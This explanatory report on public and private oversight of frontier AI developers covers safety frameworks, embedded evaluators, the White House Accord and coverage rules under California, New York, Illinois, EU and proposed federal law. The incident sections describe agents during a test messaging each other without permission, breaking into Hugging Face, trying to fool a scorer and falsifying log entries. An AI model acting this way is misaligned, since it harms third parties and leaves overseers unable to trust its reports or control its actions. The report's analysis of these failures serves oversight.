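# Public and private oversight of frontier AI developers, and the laws behind it

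## Why frontier AI developers need outside checks

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Statutes usually use computing power, revenue or spending instead.

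Oversight of these companies means finding out what risks their models carry and pressing the companies to reduce them. Governments, legislatures, courts, private auditors, insurers and the companies' own employees can all take part. In the United States, much of this oversight still depends on the companies' consent. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of the five companies and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that consists largely of voluntary measures. Members of Congress from both parties have drafted stricter bills but have not yet agreed on what a final law should contain.

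### Training, internal use and release

In training, a company adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model does well on large amounts of data and on practice tasks. Internal use is the company's own use of the trained model, before or without a public release, such as testing it, experimenting on it, or having it write code. Release means giving customers access or publishing the weights. At every stage, companies now run models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

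An AI model can cause harm even when no outside user ever touches it, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Thieves can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, and an agent connected to a computer network can do damage during training or testing. Release adds other dangers, because criminals can then misuse the model and its errors reach the public. In one respect, though, the internal stages are riskier, because the model may run with fewer safeguards. When OpenAI measures how good a model is at hacking, it switches off some of the safeguards in the customer version to see what the model can do at full strength. A law whose duties begin at release would not cover the risks that arise earlier.

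### Three reasons for outside checks

A developer knows far more about its models than anyone outside. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and that when a developer does grant deeper access, it does so by private contract and has a large say in the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details are properly confidential, such as how a company guards its weights, and others mean little without expert interpretation. These limits have led to calls for independent people to be allowed to look inside and report back.

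Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who both advocate a scheme of licensed private verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's break-ins by AI agents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates the case for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim noticed the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI did, though without knowing whose model was responsible. The claim fits Anthropic better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which it had not noticed at the time. Developers know more than outsiders about what their models do, but they can still miss things that an outside check might find.

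Frontier AI developers also need outside checks because other people bear part of the harm their systems cause. Hugging Face, an online platform for open-source AI models and datasets, had no part in the test that led to the attack and no chance to refuse the risk. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such damage. The damage in this case was modest. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Most US frontier bills address a much larger "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk of more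 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

The evidence for the third reason, competition, is thinner. In theory, a developer that holds a model back for longer testing bears the delay alone, while rivals catch up and everyone shares the benefit of the extra safety. OpenAI did report that its repairs after the attack came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it is harder to show that such losses deter companies from being careful. OpenAI paused some training voluntarily, though after the harm had occurred. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but he is the plaintiff in a pending lawsuit. In the Associated Press'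 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that Bonta singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If OpenAI is right about that, its response supports rules that bind all developers at once, so that none falls behind by being careful.

OpenAI's leaders have also argued that broad access to AI can improve safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, compared AI safeguards with the better roads, seat-belt rules and traffic laws that made driving safer without stopping people from driving, the Los Angeles Times reports. The comparison is fair, and it is compatible with outside checks because governments write traffic laws and police enforce them.

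### Who does the checking, and when

Under self-regulation, companies act alone or by agreement with each other to write their own safety rules and judge whether they have kept them. Under government regulation, a legislature sets duties, and a public agency inspects companies and punishes violations. Under a mixed form, private bodies check the companies, and a public authority decides who may do the checking and to what standard.

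American financial auditing is an example of the mixed form. Private accounting firms audit listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that Freedman and Hadfield support, would license independent verification organizations. These organizations would judge whether a developer's safety framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks) keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds.

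Such a system is attractive because it doesn't rely on companies to assess themselves, which has gone badly in other industries, or entirely on government agencies, which may lack the technical staff and speed. However, *Frontier AI Auditing*, which supports the idea, has several co-authors who work at organizations that assess AI models, and such organizations would gain business if the law required developers to hire auditors. The paper acknowledges that auditors' dependence on the companies they audit is a problem, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

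Some checks, such as tests, audits, approval of a safety framework and licensing, come before any harm. The checker has to judge a danger that has not yet appeared, and may hold up a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Incident reports, investigations, fines and damages come afterwards, when the facts are easier to establish but someone has already been harmed. The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit can still prevent some harm by making a company more careful. Later checks help least with catastrophic risk, because no penalty can undo the loss.

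### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was putting the models through a cybersecurity test. The model that did most of it was a research prototype that a small number of staff used internally and that OpenAI had no plans to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part, running in the same test with reduced safeguards.

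The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, gives most of the dates. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although OpenAI meant to keep such agents apart. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team observed both the messages and the access. The technical report describes a clearer warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the test need not stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

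OpenAI's agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about unusual activity inside its own network prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents where they should not have been.

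In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release". On 28 July it corrected this, describing the model as an internal prototype that it had never intended for the public. The correction matters to legislators because a duty to test models before release would cover a pre-release model but might not cover a prototype. Outsiders meanwhile had little information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were pressing for details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating.

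### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI ran the main investigation itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers. It identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they looked for ways to cheat on the test, kept going when a task appeared impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The difficulty of the test was a major factor. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

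OpenAI also faulted its own precautions. It had run this test without the protections it applies to its released products. In a comparable test it ran later with some of those protections in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also not extended to this test the software it used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both figures itself, in hindsight.

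OpenAI described the missed warnings inconsistently. It wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, concluding from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

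The second investigation produced a joint report from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many of the agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the activity was outside their task but took part anyway.

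OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the records they examined, the researchers also found entries that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as the researchers could tell. Falsified entries make logs less reliable for overseeing AI systems.

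The terms of this investigation limited what it could establish. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI chose the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in training in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praised the company's openness; it supplied around 1,300 full transcripts over the six days. They also wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies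 from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some judgment calls in drafting, but they stood by their substantive claims. I see no reason to doubt those claims, but the report does not assess how OpenAI managed the risk, because the investigators were not allowed to examine that.

State governments got involved later, without being invited. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of 15 states had demanded answers. It describes OpenAI as "releasing" the experimental model in July, which contradicts OpenAI's account. California opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena, and sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"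 because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI's own alert started the inquiry on 19 July, and Hugging Face provided confirmation a day later.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. As IBTimes UK cautions, this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested these allegations.

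### What to ask of any check

Four questions help in judging any form of oversight, and the investigations of the Hugging Face attack already give very different answers to them.

METR and Redwood saw the agents' raw reasoning, which is more access than most outsiders get, but only for the weeks that OpenAI selected. METR would like such inquiries to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

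Outside checks depend partly on what the checker can compel a company to disclose. METR and Redwood could ask OpenAI for more data, but OpenAI could have declined. California had a subpoena, but Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that it produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A legal power to demand documents is evidently less useful when the company can contest it for months.

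A checker that depends on the developer's fees or continued goodwill has a reason to be lenient. METR refuses payment from developers, which removes the financial pressure but not the need for their goodwill. Public funding avoids both pressures but makes the checker depend on a legislature's budget.

METR and Redwood could publish a bad finding, subject to redaction, but had no further power. Four months after the event, California is asking a judge for an injunction and for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. The most important decision came on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. No published account suggests that anyone outside the company knew of the alert that day or had the authority to overrule the staff.

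## Company self-regulation and voluntary agreements

Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to train a model further, put it through a risky test or release it. The largest ones do so under safety frameworks that they wrote and can change. Some laws now require a published framework, but some company commitments go beyond the law. When OpenAI (2026) published a document on its legal duties in May 2026, it kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

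### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists largely of rules that require a company to have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic tests the model's knowledge of biology and has also supported a long laboratory trial. A model at the threshold needs safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and stronger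 security against theft of the weights. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The test is the weakest step. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Anthropic has applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but a less careful company could conclude from the same results that its model was below the threshold.

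Senior managers then decide whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to deploy it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which dates from the 2023 framework summarized in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company's leaders to reject the group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Neither company's framework gives a veto to anyone outside its governing bodies.

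OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". After the update, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, or a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, welcomed the new attention to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) during internal use, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

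### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

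The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide measures only where it can be confident that other developers are following them too. Its own plans and its industry-wide recommendations differ most for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which Anthropic defines as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic says developers of such models should make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and published reports, but does not guarantee safety.

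Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also says that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It adds that some protections may be beyond any single company, citing RAND, a research institute, which describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

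Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). One objection to the change is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals carry on, because that is when a developer loses most by pausing. Anthropic withdrew the promise for that case before facing it, writing in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument about careless developers is reasonable, but any developer, including a careless one, can use it to justify carrying on.

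Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that it thinks pose significant extra risk. The report must address the gaps between Anthropic's protections and its recommendations for the industry, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding. Anthropic can still change its policy easily, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after version 3.0, all between April and July.

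### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

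Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It published this account a month after disclosing break-ins by its models.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. News agencies disagree about the cause. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to incidents over the summer. Within days, OpenAI had also shelved the October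 release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The evidence for all these decisions comes from company statements and press reports. Victims of the break-ins could confirm the attacks, but only someone with access to the companies' computing records could have confirmed that training had stopped, and no published account suggests that an outsider checked them. The August pause is still the best evidence that a framework can influence a company's behaviour, because OpenAI cited one of its own thresholds as a cause. But the pause came weeks after a very public security failure, so embarrassment and fear of legal action may have mattered as much.

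### The pledge to admit embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. He also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate globally, neither of which Anthropic could deliver alone. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

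Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and so stands to gain from deeper access, but the argument is sound because the main model in that attack was an internal prototype.

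Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, now had employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

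Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

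OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

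The most detailed published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no fee and says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

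Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it had found a problem in the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it could have told the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted report, but it could not have told the public.

Apollo Research faces limits on what it can learn from OpenAI's staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research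 group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These could show how staff responded to a warning like the one on 27 June.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack, so he knew the subject well, but his firing also gave him reason to be critical. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz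 seems right that the programme is valuable and its evaluators are credible, but that it does not fulfil the September pledge.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance explained that day, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by a law firm, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

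1. Internal controls during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor that independently assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The layers resemble a conventional corporate audit system, but Baker Botts reports that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear they are. In the firm's summary, the layers set no minimum level of access for the auditor. A company could therefore hire an auditor on much narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic and still claim to have met its commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported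 that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put the internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, but METR's work at Anthropic was already under way. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

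### Do voluntary rules survive competition?

Voluntary rules have two advantages, speed and expertise. METR had access to Anthropic's systems about a month after Amodei's essay, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law requiring it. Anthropic's staff also knew enough about their models to design classifiers that block help with weapons. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas.

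Companies have a worse record on promises that demand more of them. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 commitment, which by its own account it could meet alone and at reasonable cost. It dropped its commitment to pause before reaching the higher levels, where compliance might have been impossible without help from others. OpenAI allowed for weaker release standards if a rival moved first. Two months after Altman promised employee-like access, it offered most of its evaluators considerably less. The pauses in August and September show that companies sometimes accept delay despite competition, but those pauses came after things had gone wrong, and the companies decided when to resume.

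Anthropic does not regard self-regulation as enough. It writes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. A common rule would address Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its pledge, at least among the companies the rule covers. Developers abroad could still press ahead, so Anthropic also wants countries to harmonize their standards.

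## Which developers the laws cover and what they must disclose

A rule for all frontier developers has to define who counts as one. By the end of 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was before the US Congress. California's SB 53 was the first of the American laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of it.

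### The tests for coverage

Coverage under the American texts depends first on the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

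The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two figures. Illinois modeled SB 315 on the California law and kept its revenue test, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm adds that the three laws cover any developer whose models users in those states can access, which is effectively every major developer in the world.

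The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but sorts developers into two size tiers based on their spending on AI development as well as their revenue. The EU AI Act has no size test and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Law | Status | Test for the model | Size test for heavier duties |
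|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026; framework duty from 1 January 2028 | "Frontier model", on California's pattern | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025 | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | None |
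| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months: *large*, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; *very large*, over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

Suppose an invented company, Northmoor, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in Europe and America. Only the EU's rules for systemic risk apply. The next year it starts a training run that it expects to take 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This makes it a frontier developer under the American tests, even though the new model's capabilities are not yet known. Its revenue last year was $200 million, so the states do not treat it as a large developer. It must publish a basic report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety framework.

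The FRONTIER Act would treat Northmoor more strictly. If the company had spent $1.5 billion on AI over the past three years, it would already be a large developer and would have to publish a framework and get an outside audit every year. It would reach the top tier only after taking in more than $5 billion and spending at least $10 billion within 36 months. In that tier, a licensed private body must assess the developer's safeguards.

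Now suppose that Northmoor sells nothing, raises $12 billion from investors, and uses its models only for its own research. It has no revenue, so it isn't large under any of the American tests, including the FRONTIER Act's, which require both revenue and spending. It never releases a model, so it never has to publish a report on one. The EU rules probably don't apply either, because they depend on a company putting a model on the market. Northmoor could be running one of the most capable models in the world and only have to give the American authorities incident reports. A test based on spending alone would close this gap.

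### Companies or models?

Much of what legislators want to control concerns a company as a whole rather than any one model, such as who guards the weights, who can overrule the safety staff and what employees do with unreleased prototypes. A law that applied only to particular released models would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 instead requires a large developer's framework to apply to all its frontier models. Size tests also spare universities and start-ups, and the California Legislature gives "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one of its aims.

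The drawback is that a small company can build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledge in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that another law may then be needed.

Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and a developer can use little computing power to train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. A model can also perform better with more computing time per problem after training, and none of these thresholds include that time. As chips improve, 10²⁶ operations will become affordable for companies far from the frontier. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a company has used.

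Even so, the measure is hard to replace because a company can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test. It works tolerably well as a first filter, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

The laws differ on who can update their definitions and thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Earlier drafts of the California law would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

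Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would release companies that had fallen behind the frontier, but it would not extend coverage to a dangerous model that took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, although the bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of advances in efficiency.

### Publishing a framework and following it

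A large developer in California must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The company decides what the framework says about each topic, so a company that sets its thresholds very high has still covered that topic.

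New York words its framework requirement slightly more strictly than California does, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. The difference could matter because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a list of ten topics, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds a yearly outside audit.

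The FRONTIER Act goes further than the other American texts in regulating the content of frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them at least once a year. A company could then be out of compliance because its framework was too weak, not only because it had omitted something or broken a commitment.

SB 53's most important change to self-regulation is that a company must now follow its own framework or risk a civil penalty. Previously, it risked only criticism. The company can still change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026.

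Penalties for breaking promises may also encourage developers to make vaguer ones. OpenAI describes its legal duties in a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents make it clearer what the law requires. They may also prevent the attorney general from enforcing a company's more ambitious promises, if a court accepts that only the legal document is the "frontier AI framework". No court has yet ruled on this.

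### Reports on new models and internal use

When a frontier developer of any size releases a new or substantially modified model in California, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies were already publishing with their models, so the law mostly made their existing practice mandatory.

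Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that others can check the claims more easily, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. It would also let a company delay publishing a report on a model that it supplies confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report on time.

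California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition covers anything a developer says on the subject, including in interviews. The equivalent rule in the FRONTIER Act is narrower, covering only statements in model reports that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading.

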